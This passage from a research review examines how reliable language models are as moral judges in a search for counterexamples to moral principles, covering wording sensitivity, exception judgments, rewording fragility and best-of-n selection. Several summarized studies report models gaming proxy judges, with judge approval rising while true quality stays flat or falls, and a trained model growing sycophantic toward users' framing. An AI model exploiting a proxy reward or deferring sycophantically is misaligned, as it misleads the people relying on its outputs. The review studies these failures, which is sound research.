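Schröder and colleagues suspected that the 0.95 correlation was so high because the scenarios, or very similar text, were common in the model's training data. They rewrote 30 of the scenarios to change the meaning while keeping nearly all the words, sometimes by altering a single letter. They then recruited 400 people in the United States, kept the 374 who passed an attention check, and randomly assigned each to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios on the −4 to +4 scale.

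Four models rated both versions ten times: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and Centaur, a version of that Llama model trained further on about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments. The models received some rated examples and the same instructions as the people, including a warning that strange words in the items were not errors.

On the original items, all four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99, which reproduces Dillion and colleagues' finding. On the reworded items, the correlation fell to 0.46 for GPT-3.5, 0.53 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.61 for Centaur and 0.64 for Llama. People's average rating of an item changed by 2.20 points between versions, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama and 1.25 for Centaur. The table gives average ratings for five of the items.

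| Act, with the changed wording | People, original | People, reworded | GPT-4o-mini, original | GPT-4o-mini, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | −1.35 | 3.86 | 3.81 |
| Closing the elevator door on an elderly neighbor → mosquito | −2.36 | 1.22 | −3.47 | −3.28 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame → shave him | −2.94 | 0.48 | −3.90 | −3.82 |
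| Taking a shortcut → running on the marathon course in order to win | −2.51 | 1.22 | −3.80 | −3.90 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 | 1.24 | −3.96 | −1.59 |

GPT-4o-mini rated the campaign for rightfully convicted prisoners almost as highly as the campaign for innocent ones, and it rated shutting out a mosquito almost as badly as shutting out a neighbor. For the marathon runner, the model error (−3.90 − 1.22 = −5.12 points) is larger than the average gap suggests, because the reworded act is what every competitor does.

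Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalize across similar text rather than similar meaning. The data for GPT-4o-mini fit this well, since its ratings of the original and reworded versions correlated at 0.99. The evidence is weaker for Llama and Centaur, whose correlations of 0.80 and 0.83 did not differ significantly from the human correlation of 0.54 after correction for multiple tests. A separate test found that the wording changes affected these two models differently from people (p = 0.007 and p = 0.003). But a model whose ratings shift half as much as people's has picked up some of the change in meaning, so the failure looks partial. Centaur's extra training on human responses made almost no difference.

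The items are open to criticism. Some are bizarre, such as blocking one's wife from leaving earth or interacting with aliens, and people disagreed widely about many of them. For example, the human ratings of the item about rightfully convicted prisoners had a standard deviation of 2.93 points on an eight-point range. However, about 187 people rated each version, so the averages are precise to within a few tenths of a point, and random noise in the human ratings can't explain the drop in correlation. A few people may also have missed the changes in wording. Helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection still got an average rating of 1.76. Readers might also reasonably have taken "shave" for a typing error where "shame" would make a better story, though the instructions ruled that out.

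The age of the models is a more serious limitation. All four date from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-4o-mini was a small model even then, so their mistakes don't show that the strongest models of late 2026 would rate the mosquito like the neighbor. The test is easy to repeat because the items and human ratings are public, but a newer model may have seen the items in training, which would make a good score weaker evidence. In Drucker and Mahowald's study, Claude Opus 4.5 was lenient towards counterexamples. This is some indirect evidence that newer models can still misjudge unusual cases, though those cases concerned definitions rather than permissible acts.

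### Predicting when people allow an exception

Many counterexamples are cases where an act breaks a familiar rule but people think it permissible, or where a principle permits breaking the rule but people object. A judge for counterexample search therefore has to predict when people make exceptions. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine et al., 2022) tested language models on this. Those models are now outdated, but such a judge would still have to pass a similar test.

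The test has 148 short cases about three rules: don't cut in line, don't interfere with someone else's property, and don't jump into the pool in a "cannonball". The team invented the pool rule for an imaginary summer camp so that no model could have learned its exceptions from text. The cases for each rule vary systematically in whether breaking the rule defeats its purpose, and in who gains or loses and by how much. Between 60 and 86 people judged each of the example cases that Jin and colleagues print. Only 5% would let someone whose flight leaves in three hours skip to the front, but 88% would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar order without waiting. Three percent thought a man named Hank may break all his neighbor's windows for a hundred dollars, while 87% thought he may paint over a mural by the neighbor's daughter if a stranger would otherwise shoot Hank's son.

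In 39% of all cases, most people allowed the exception, so a judge that always answers "no" is right 61% of the time. Delphi was also right 61% of the time, and on lines and property it scored the same as that judge. InstructGPT, a leading model of 2022, reached 64%. About 98% of Delphi's errors and 99% of InstructGPT's came from refusing exceptions that most people allowed.

Jin and colleagues then had InstructGPT work through the purpose of the rule, who would be affected and what was at stake before giving a verdict. This follows contractualism, the view that moral decisions should rest on what the people affected could agree to. Accuracy rose only to 66%, but the errors became more balanced, with two-thirds of them refusals to allow an exception. On a score that penalizes neglecting either answer, the model improved from 54 to 64, where random guessing gets 49. With or without the intermediate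 steps, its probabilities missed the share of people who would allow each exception by 0.38 on average, compared with 0.35 for random guessing. Because a search ranks cases by a graded score rather than a yes or no, this error matters more for it than the accuracy figures.

The team also looked at why InstructGPT failed. In 79% of cases, its explanation cited the literal rule and ignored the new circumstances. It would forbid cannonballs into the pool even on a day with no art class to disturb. It also did worse than chance when asked whether an act went against the rule's purpose. For cases about cutting in line for a bathroom, the similarity of two cases' wording correlated at 0.90 with the similarity of its verdicts on them, but over all 148 cases the correlation was only 0.19. The bathroom result resembles what Schröder and colleagues found three years later.

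A judge that allows too few exceptions distorts a search differently depending on the principle. If the principle is that nobody may ever cut in line, the diabetic is a good counterexample. But the judge rates the act as wrong, so its verdict matches the principle, the case gets a low conflict score, and the search discards it. If the principle is that one may cut in line whenever it does more good than harm, the diabetic may go first, and most people would agree. The same judge gives this case a high conflict score, and the search reports a false counterexample. Strict principles would look safer than they are, and flexible ones would look worse. A bias toward allowing too many exceptions would reverse both effects. Testing a judge on exceptions therefore requires measuring the direction of its errors as well as their number.

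### Moral ratings that agree while related ratings do not

Two studies from 2026 compare models and people on more than a single moral rating. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models distinguish between different kinds of goodness. They wrote 17 sentences about acts ranging from very immoral to very moral, then made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. In a second set, they varied the price of an irrelevant object, such as a watch, across four levels instead. People rated the first set for morality and grammar, and the two ratings were practically uncorrelated (r = 0.05).

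Cho and colleagues closely examined three open-weight models, whose moral ratings correlated with people's at 0.91, 0.97 and 0.98 and hardly at all with grammar. But the same models' grammar ratings correlated with people's moral ratings at 0.37 to 0.43. On a scale from −10 to +10, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 rated the grammar of a grammatically flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77, and that of a sentence about funding clean water at 9.29. Price estimates showed a similar effect in a wider range of models, including the small GPT-5.4 nano of March 2026, whose price ratings correlated with moral value at 0.46 and with real prices at 0.60. Closed models did not show the grammar effect. Intervening on the internal activations associated with morality corrected the conflation, which supports the view that moral value caused it.

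This result is mildly encouraging for the use of a learned moral judge, since bad spelling and expensive watches did not sway its moral ratings. It is more worrying for the rest of the pipeline. If a model checks whether an act meets the best-outcome principle's condition, its moral disapproval of the act could distort that factual estimate, as it distorted prices. Cho and colleagues did not test estimates of that kind, so this risk still needs to be checked.

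Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared how people and models judge a physician who discovers fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two samples, of 125 and 742 people, had rated the physician's character and motives on six-point scales, and five models from 2024 and 2025 did the same.

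The models' character ratings followed the human pattern across the four versions, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 for the smaller sample. Each correlation is based on only four averages, and Wu and Dreher warn against relying on them. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, reached 0.92 even though it rated staying silent and going to the newspaper almost identically, at 4.09 and 4.08.

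Ratings of the physician's motives diverged much more. People in the smaller sample thought a physician who reported the fraud wanted to help others no more than one who kept quiet (a difference of −0.01 points), while all five models rated this motive higher for the physician who reported, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points. Reporting also raised people's ratings of hostility towards colleagues by 0.66 points, but the models' ratings changed little or inconsistently. People who saw hostility also judged the physician's character more harshly, and this link was weaker in four of the five models. Wu and Dreher caution that many model ratings were at the top of the scale, which can distort such links.

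A model judge could misread motives and still predict the human verdict when a principle mentions only outcomes or rights. But some principles make the permissibility of an act depend on the intention behind it, and a search for cases that test these principles would vary the motives. A judge that rates whistleblowers as more altruistic and less hostile than people do could then mispredict the verdicts in those cases, even though it predicts verdicts well for the average whistleblower.

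### Agreement among the most extreme cases

In most of these studies, the correlation covers cases ranging from clearly good acts to clearly terrible ones. A judge that can tell kindness from cruelty will get a high correlation on such a set even if it can't rank two cruel acts. A search for counterexamples needs a judge that can make those finer distinctions, because after modest selection the judge rates every remaining case near the end of its scale.

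Suppose that a judge's ratings correlate with people's at r over all cases, that the relationship is a straight line, and that the scatter around it is the same everywhere. If the search keeps only cases whose judge ratings have u times the original standard deviation, the correlation among the kept cases is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

A correlation of 0.95 falls to 0.52 when the spread is cut to a fifth, and to 0.29 when it is cut to a tenth. These figures are for the favorable case, in which the judge's errors are no larger among extreme cases than among ordinary ones.

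The averages that Schröder and colleagues published for each item give a correlation of 0.99 between GPT-4o-mini and people over all 30 acts in their original wording. The correlation is 0.56 among the 14 acts that the model rated below zero and −0.09 among the 16 it rated above zero. These two figures are rough because the groups are small, but they show that nearly all of the 0.99 comes from sorting the acts into good and bad rather than ranking them within each group. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the model's ratings are as strong as people's. On average, GPT-4o-mini gave the 14 bad acts −3.86 and people gave them −2.75. Wu and Dreher cite a similar result from Grizzard and colleagues, where model and human averages correlated almost perfectly even though the model's rating differed from the human average on most scenarios.

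On the reworded items, GPT-4o-mini's ratings and people's ratings have a correlation of only 0.06 among the 14 acts that the model rated below zero. If a principle permitted all 30 reworded acts, a search for the highest conflict score would select the person who runs on the marathon course in order to win, followed by the one who shaves an elder's beard. The top five cases have an average rating of −3.73 from GPT-4o-mini and −0.05 from people. Schröder and colleagues designed these items to expose a weakness, so an ordinary generator would produce such cases much less often. But when a search keeps only the lowest-rated cases out of thousands, a few such cases are enough to fill its list.

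## Can a search find scenarios that the judge gets wrong?

Cases that a model misjudges are easy to find. People have found them by hand in minutes, and automatically rewriting scenarios changes many model verdicts even when the underlying conflict stays the same. Researchers know much less about what happens when a moral score itself is used for selection or training.

### Errors that people find by hand

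In *Despite “super-human” performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics*, Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman (2022) had GPT-3 label short scenarios from ETHICS, a public dataset, as wrong or not wrong. For each scenario, they filled the prompt with labelled examples that shared words with it. This raised accuracy to 94.5%, above the 93.7% of the human workers they recruited.

People and GPT-3 made different kinds of errors. Going by the workers' explanations, 44% of their errors came from assuming something different about the scenario, and others came from cultural differences or clicking the wrong button. GPT-3's errors were often obvious mistakes, and 59% of them were on scenarios where no human disagreed with the label.

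Albrecht and colleagues then reworded scenarios to make GPT-3 fail. The dataset labels "I poured the hot coffee into the cup" as not wrong. When they changed it to "I dumped the burning hot coffee into the cup", GPT-3 misjudged it. They collected new human labels for the reworded scenarios, which confirmed that the meaning and the right verdict were largely unchanged, so these are model errors and not human bias. Many of the verdicts they flipped were among GPT-3's most confident correct ones. Most rewordings took a few minutes, with no automation and no access to the model's internals.

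GPT-3 is long outdated, and a current model would probably judge the coffee scenario correctly. At the time, a larger model alone did not seem likely to fix such errors, because on some scenarios the larger versions of GPT-3 were more confident of the wrong verdict than the smaller ones. Accuracy figures are still limited because a test set samples ordinary cases, so a judge can match or beat people on it and still make errors that anyone can find by choosing cases deliberately.

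A second hand-made test used Moral Stories, a dataset of short stories about characters who follow or break a social norm. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, edited stories from the dataset in several ways and tested a small classifier that had labelled 99.6% of the original test stories correctly. When he changed a detail so that the correct label reversed, accuracy fell to 51.6%, about what guessing would achieve. In one story, for example, he changed the cigarettes that a child gives her classmates to candy cigarettes. Schröder and colleagues found the same weakness in larger models.

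Fitzgerald's other edits are closer to what a search might exploit, because they add an evaluation without changing the facts. Accuracy fell to 77.1% when the text stated a false moral verdict outright, such as that Sam "behaves morally" by shooting a man who took his parking space. It fell to 59.4% when the text only implied the verdict. Swapping names or genders had no effect.

Fitzgerald alone made the edits and set the labels, and some of his groups are small. He also concedes that loaded wording might lead even a human to label a story differently. If so, part of the drop reflects human bias that the classifier predicted correctly. Either way, a scenario generator could use loaded wording to make an innocent act look like a counterexample, as in the invented case of the nurse.

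### Rewriting thousands of dilemmas

Hand-made cases prove that errors exist but don't show how often an arbitrary change of wording causes one. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) measured this on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. A language model rewrote each post in 11 ways. Three were surface edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather. Six were persuasive additions, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". The last two retold the conflict, one in the first person without the forum's jargon and the other in the third person.

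Four models then decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault in each version. They could also give no verdict. The table shows the share of verdicts that differed from the model's usual verdict on the original post. The first column instead shows the share of original posts on which three identical runs did not all agree.

| Model | Runs not unanimous, no edits | Surface edits | Persuasive additions | Change of point of view |
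|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits do little more than random variation between runs. Their comparison is generous to the models, because three runs fail to be unanimous more often than one new run departs from the majority. When a model wavers between two verdicts, chance flips should occur only a third to two-thirds as often as the first column suggests. For GPT-4.1 that would be 1.3% to 2.6%, well below the 7.3% observed, so even irrelevant details probably had some effect on it. For DeepSeek V3, chance could account for nearly all the flips.

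Persuasive additions did not always work as intended. In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea although caffeine gives her severe anxiety. Three of the four models blamed nobody in the original version. When his closing question became the statement "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him. That sentence reveals something about the narrator's attitude, so the change in verdict isn't clearly a mistake. The same doubt applies to the other persuasive additions, which describe what friends think or how someone has behaved before.

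Verdict flips after a change in point of view are harder to excuse, because the change is supposed to preserve the conflict. If people would give the same verdict on both versions, each flip means that the model is wrong on at least one of them. Its average error rate over the two versions is then at least half the flip rate, or about 12%. But nobody collected human verdicts on the rewritten posts. Two reviewers checked 100 of them and agreed that all kept the core conflict, but that doesn't show that readers would still blame the same person. People may well judge a stranger described in the third person differently from a narrator who asks for their opinion. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tailored their evaluation prompts to the format of each version, which could have caused some of the flips.

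A search over wordings could turn modest flip rates into a serious problem. Suppose each description of an innocent act has a 5% chance of misleading the judge. With 20 independent descriptions, the chance that at least one misleads it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A real counterexample already scores high when described plainly, so rewording can raise its score only a little. Searching over wordings therefore favors false counterexamples.

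In practice the tellings would not be independent. Three surface edits and four models give 12 judgments per post. If each judgment had flipped independently 7.5% of the time, 61% of posts would have had at least one flip. Only 41% did, because the flips were concentrated in certain posts, but that is still far more than the average rate of 7.5% suggests. These figures count any change between verdict categories, whereas a search for counterexamples needs a judge to strongly condemn an act, and such large errors are presumably rarer.

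The posts with unstable verdicts tended to be contested. Verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed the other party. Rewording a post also flipped the verdict more often if the model's answers varied between identical runs. Moral philosophers often test principles on contested cases, so a judge may be least stable on the cases they care about most.

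The instructions given to the judge mattered about as much as the point of view. On original posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions into the system message, where developers normally set a model's behavior, changed 22.5%. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models only the post, without asking for a verdict, and classified the free-form replies, the share that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Two searches that use the same model and scenarios but different prompts could therefore return different counterexamples.

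Longer reasoning did not remove this instability. Four models that reason before answering, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, changed 19.4% of their verdicts in the comparison of prompts. When a model checked or reconsidered its conclusion under all three prompts, its verdicts agreed 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it never did. Hard dilemmas probably cause both the checking and the disagreement, so this difference doesn't show that checking makes verdicts worse. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

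### Selecting outputs by a moral score

None of the tests so far selected cases by the judge's score. Albrecht and colleagues chose their attacks by intuition, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva rewrote every post in the same fixed ways. In an early example of score-based selection, Jiang and colleagues used Delphi's verdicts to re-rank possible continuations of a story. This is a form of best-of-n, with a moral judge in place of a general reward model. Others used Delphi to steer game-playing agents towards social norms, and the Jiminy Cricket project (2021) used a moral classifier to shape game agents' behavior.

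These systems select for approval, so they are vulnerable to acts that the judge wrongly approves. A search against the best-outcome principle selects for disapproval instead. Since a judge can make one of these errors more often than the other, good results in story writing or games would be weak evidence that such a search is reliable.

### A model trained on its own verdicts

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, October 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the closest thing to a direct test of training against a moral judge. It tests whether a model that learns to argue better about moral dilemmas also judges them better. A small model from Google's Gemma 4 family, with 4.5 billion effective parameters, both wrote and judged the arguments.

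The dilemmas came from four nineteenth-century novels: *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger Gemma model extracted 185 conflicts between two duties and translated each into logical statements. A logic program then checked that a person could fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 dilemmas passed. Each dilemma appeared with five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, and the model had to argue within the one assigned.

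For each dilemma and framework, the model wrote eight answers. It then compared all 28 pairs in both orders, 56 judgments in total, and picked the better argument each time. If its choice changed when the order changed, the pair counted as a tie. From these results the team estimated a strength s for each answer, with the probability that answer i beats answer j given by

e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + ν·e^(s_j)), where ν > 1.

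The number ν allows for ties. Two equally strong answers each win with probability 1/(1 + ν), and otherwise they tie. The reinforcement learning reward was an answer's strength minus a penalty for being longer than the other answers in its group. The judge changed along with the writer because they were the same model.

Before training, the judge tracked human opinion reasonably well. It was tested on 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments with crowdsourced quality ratings, and it chose the same argument in both presentation orders for about two-thirds of them. Among those consistent choices, it picked the argument that people rated higher 78.5% of the time, and 93.3% of the time where the human preference was strongest. A Gemma model with about 31 billion parameters was only slightly more accurate, at 80.4%, but it had no consistent choice on just 10.7% of pairs, compared with 33.5% for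 the smaller judge.

Training made the model use "must" and "should" much more often. Their use rose by about one standard deviation between its first and second pass over the dilemmas, while "because" and "although" became rarer. Its sentences also became shorter and simpler. These changes occurred under all five frameworks, so the model was changing how it argued rather than moving toward one moral doctrine. Kantian vocabulary became slightly rarer even in answers that were supposed to be Kantian.

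The reward explains much of this shift. Among competing answers to the same prompt, the judge favored "must" and "should" more than any other feature the team measured. Of the features that changed consistently across three training runs, half were significantly linked to the reward, and 82% of those changed in the direction associated with higher reward. A few changes went against the reward. For example, bullet points became more common even though the judge slightly disfavored them.

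Answers also grew from 780 to 1,078 words despite the length penalty, which compared each answer only with the other seven in its group. If all eight become 300 words longer, the penalty stays the same. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues think that the growth was a by-product of the new style. Candidates in a counterexample search could also become longer or more severe if the search penalizes length or severity only relative to other candidates.

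The team then tested the model on three sets of questions it had not trained on. They checked whether its verdict on an ambiguous choice changed when they swapped the order of the two options, how it answered everyday requests for advice, and whether it could pick the correct moral of a fable from five options.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
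| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more consistent and more direct. Moral sycophancy (third row), the tendency to agree with whoever is speaking, barely changed. The model also became somewhat more willing to accept the premises of a question, and its accuracy on fables fell by 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.8). De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict does so in the easiest way, by accepting whatever the user has already assumed. They did not test this explanation.

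One further training run replaced the novels with machine-written dilemmas, and another also applied the training to the model's private reasoning. Both kept the gain in consistency but left the model more sycophantic than the main run did, by 4.6 and 3.7 points. The machine-written dilemmas produced most of the same style, so the style probably came from the judge's preferences and not from the novels' prose.

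Four well-chosen examples in the prompt also made the model more consistent, without any training. They cut the order effect to 2.1% and sycophancy to 26.8%, but raised acceptance of the user's framing to 29.0%. A developer who checked only whether verdicts survive a change of order would have chosen the examples and missed this increase.

Three of the table's five rows need no judge, and the model under test judged the other two. The larger Gemma model's ratings also showed indirect advice falling and acceptance of framing rising, but at very different levels. It rated 54.3% of the untrained model's replies as accepting the user's framing, compared with 5.2% in the small model's ratings. No human checked either figure, so only the direction of change deserves much trust.

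The experiment doesn't establish that the whole result is overoptimization of a moral proxy, because the gold standard for this reward would be human ratings of the trained model's arguments, and no human rated them. The judge had weak preferences of its own, the model learned them, and measures outside the reward stayed flat or got worse. But people might still have found the later arguments better, as the judge did, even though the model chose the wrong moral for more fables. The experiment also produced no curve to compare with those of Gao and colleagues. The rewards only rank answers within a group of eight, so they can't show how far the judge's approval rose over time, and the main tests compare the model before training with the model at the end. The team trained one size of model and ran each version once.

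The study is better evidence that a learned judge's stylistic preferences can spread through everything a model writes. A scenario generator trained against a moral judge would likewise be rewarded for learning the style of narration that draws the judge's harshest verdicts. Testing the judge's accuracy on human-written texts would do little to reveal this. On the human-written arguments, the small judge's overall choices agreed most often with its ratings of rhetoric, but on the model's own answers they agreed with those ratings least often. After training, the judge was as accurate as before on the human-written pairs that both versions could decide, but it failed to decide on 47.3% of all pairs, up from 33.5%. The same model's moral verdicts had become more consistent, while its comparisons of arguments had become less so.

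The largest gap in this evidence is the lack of human ratings. The errors that Albrecht and colleagues found in GPT-3 are the best established, because they had people label the cases it got wrong. But they wrote those cases by hand, so the labels can't show how human verdicts on the cases a search selects change as the search optimizes more strongly for the judge's score.

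## Do the reward-model curves carry over to counterexample search?

No published study seems to have tracked human ratings as a search for moral counterexamples applied stronger selection, so any forecast has to rely on results from reward models. Best-of-n works the same way on scenarios as on chatbot answers, and with an imperfect judge the selected cases will on average be weaker than their scores suggest. It is much less certain that human ratings of those cases would eventually fall, as the gold scores did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A counterexample search differs from those experiments in ways that could flatten the curve or make the fall start earlier.

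### What corresponds to what

| Reward-model experiment | Counterexample search |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Moral principle |
| Policy | Scenario generator |
| Response | Scenario |
| Proxy reward | Conflict score computed from the judge's rating |
| Gold reward model | Panel of people who rate the same act |
| Gold score, averaged over many prompts | Human conflict score, often for one principle |

The human conflict score is −v(x)·H(x), the judge's formula with people's average rating H(x) in place of J(x). If the curves carry over, people will find the selected acts increasingly at odds with the principle up to some n, then less so as n grows further, even though the judge's score keeps rising. The best-of-n formula can't hold for arbitrarily large n, because it allows the gold score to fall without limit, while people rate on a scale from −4 to +4.

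The last row of the table matters because a search that tests one principle is like a single question. Gao and colleagues got smooth curves by averaging over questions, but their curves for single questions were jagged, so the search's curve may be jagged too.

A judge's overall agreement with people also poorly predicts how well it chooses among cases for one principle. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured a similar gap on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four serious responses from Llama models. GPT-5 scored them from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared the scores with stored quality labels. The correlation was 0.47 over all responses but only 0.27 when he subtracted each prompt's average. Picking the response GPT-5 scored highest gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that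 a perfect judge would have given.

Most of the variation, 74% in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the labels, was between prompts. Some prompts get poor answers from every model, and a judge that gives those answers low scores will agree more with the labels without being any better at choosing between answers to the same prompt. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to each set, the overall correlation rose to 0.82, though GPT-5 was no better at distinguishing the other responses. Studies of moral ratings that mix kind acts with terrible ones inflate agreement in the same way.

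Stronger judges may do much better. Landesberg also tested five judges on 500 of the prompts, and they achieved between 19% (Llama 3.3) and 69% (GPT-5.2) of the possible improvement. All five had a lower correlation within prompts than overall. Landesberg describes the labels as proxies for true quality, and he tested only a single choice among four candidates. His results therefore show how a judge can miss much of the benefit of selection, but not whether stronger selection does harm.

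### Unusual cases from the start

Gao and colleagues' proxies were trained on the policy's own answers, so at the start of optimization they scored text similar to their training data. A counterexample search usually begins by asking the generator for strange cases, because philosophers have already thought of the ordinary ones. The KL divergence is still zero at this point, no matter how much the cases differ from the judge's training data. If failures outside the training data cause the fall in the reward-model curves, as Gao and colleagues believe, a counterexample search may start near the point where the curves begin to fall, or past it.

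Principles that have few counterexamples are also harder to test. Say that the judge flags a case when its conflict score passes some threshold. Let ρ be the share of all cases that it flags, p the share that are real counterexamples, and ε the share of the remaining cases that it flags wrongly. The false share of the flagged cases is then

(1 − p)ε / ρ.

If ε is 0.05%, about 5% of flagged cases are false when the judge flags one case in 100 for a principle, and about half are false when it flags one in 1,000. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses this formula for mathematics problems. When human experts rechecked solutions that an automatic checker had accepted, they found more false acceptances on problems that had needed more attempts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports the same pattern in programming, where a few attempts solve the easy tasks and wrong programs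 are more likely to pass on the hard ones. Both results come from comparing different problems, but for a single principle with a fixed threshold, drawing more scenarios doesn't change the expected share of flagged cases that are false.

A better scenario generator might make the false cases more convincing. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) compared programs by 17 models on a coding benchmark, using a basic and a more thorough set of tests. Of the wrong programs, 1.5% of those by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, passed the basic tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o. Gao and colleagues saw no such effect between their two policy sizes. With reward models, Iyengar found that a larger model's wrong answers passed a fixed threshold more often, but the difference disappeared when he reset the threshold for each model so that equal shares of correct answers passed. Anyone who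 changes the scenario generator should therefore measure the judge's error rates again.

### Scores that tie at the top

Reward models give scores with many decimal places and no upper limit. A judge that rates acts from −4 to +4 will give many scenarios the same rating, and the conflict score can't go above 4. In Landesberg's main experiment, GPT-5 used only about 20 different values on its 100-point scale. Two responses to the same prompt got the same score 67% of the time, and at least two responses shared the top score 99% of the time.

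Suppose the judge gives the maximum conflict score of 4 to 1% of all scenarios. Best-of-n then selects one of them with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for n = 100 and over 99% for n = 500. After that, extra candidates change almost nothing, because the search picks at random among scenarios that all score 4. The KL divergence can't exceed ln(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats, although the usual formula gives 8.2 nats for n = 10,000. Iyengar proves more generally that as n grows, the chance that the selected candidate is correct approaches the share of correct candidates among those with the top score.

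A bounded scale should therefore make the human curve level off, but possibly at a low level and after a fall. If 30% of the cases that score 3 are real counterexamples but only 10% of those that score 4 are, the results will get worse as n grows and then stay at 10%. Something like this happened in the data Iyengar analyzed from a system that combined the scores of many judges and reward models. On hard science questions, the answer with the highest combined score was right about 43% of the time, while an answer that one randomly chosen judge had accepted was right 46% to 49% of the time. On mathematics problems, the combined score did clearly better.

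A finer score would break the ties, but it helps only if the extra detail reflects real differences. When Landesberg averaged five scores per response in a 500-prompt pilot, ties at the top fell from 99% to 29% of prompts, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Asking GPT-5 to compare two responses directly worked much better, raising the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. But when the judge compared every pair among four candidates, it chose worse than when it scored each separately. GPT-4.1-mini's share fell from 26% to 12% on 100 prompts, and GPT-5's fell from 80% to 69% on 40 prompts.

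### A general model as the judge

A search for moral counterexamples would probably use a large general model with a written prompt as its judge, instead of a small reward model trained for the task. The general model may encode far more knowledge about morality, but the number of relevant comparisons in its training is unknown, so Aouad and colleagues' rule can't be used to determine how hard to select on its scores.

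People can also overfit a judge's prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes developers who tuned a judge of code quality on ten cases, improving its fit to those ten rather than to human judgment in general. In a separate effort, they revised a judge's prompt over six rounds and compared its scores with expert labels for 54 code repositories. Only one round clearly improved the match, and even then the judge gave the expert's exact score 52% of the time. Someone who tunes a moral judge on the transplant case and a few other famous examples could easily overfit in the same way.

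Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, directly tested best-of-n with a prompted judge, though on code. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, then, acting as the judge, accepted or rejected each program without running it. Zhou selected a program the judge had accepted, if there was one, and checked it against hidden tests. As n rose from 1 to 16, the share of selected programs that the judge accepted rose from about 47% to 88%, while the share that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the gap between the two shares at n = 16 was 38 points instead of 59.

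So the judge's approval became almost unrelated to quality, but quality didn't fall. Iyengar's result predicts this for a judge that only accepts or rejects, because all accepted programs tie. Choosing among sixteen candidates is also only 1.8 nats of selection, so quality could still fall at larger n with a finer score.

Reinforcement learning against language-model judges has produced a clear fall in gold-standard scores. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained against 1.7-billion-parameter judges received very high scores from those judges. The gold standard was a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and its scores for policies trained against non-reasoning judges fell very low. With judges that reasoned before answering, gold-standard scores peaked higher and declined less. Raychev and colleagues found a lower peak with reasoning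 judges, so it is unclear whether a reasoning judge would make a moral search safer. Neither study used human ratings, and both fine-tuned their judges.

### Revising a case with the judge's help

A search can also revise a promising scenario repeatedly, using the judge's comments. The closest test of this is in a very different field. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) had a small Gemini model turn images of tables into HTML. The same model then judged the result, scoring it from 0 to 100 and listing errors, and revised it, seven times in all. Kim compared every version with a fixed reference, using a similarity measure from 0 to 1 that the model was not shown in either role.

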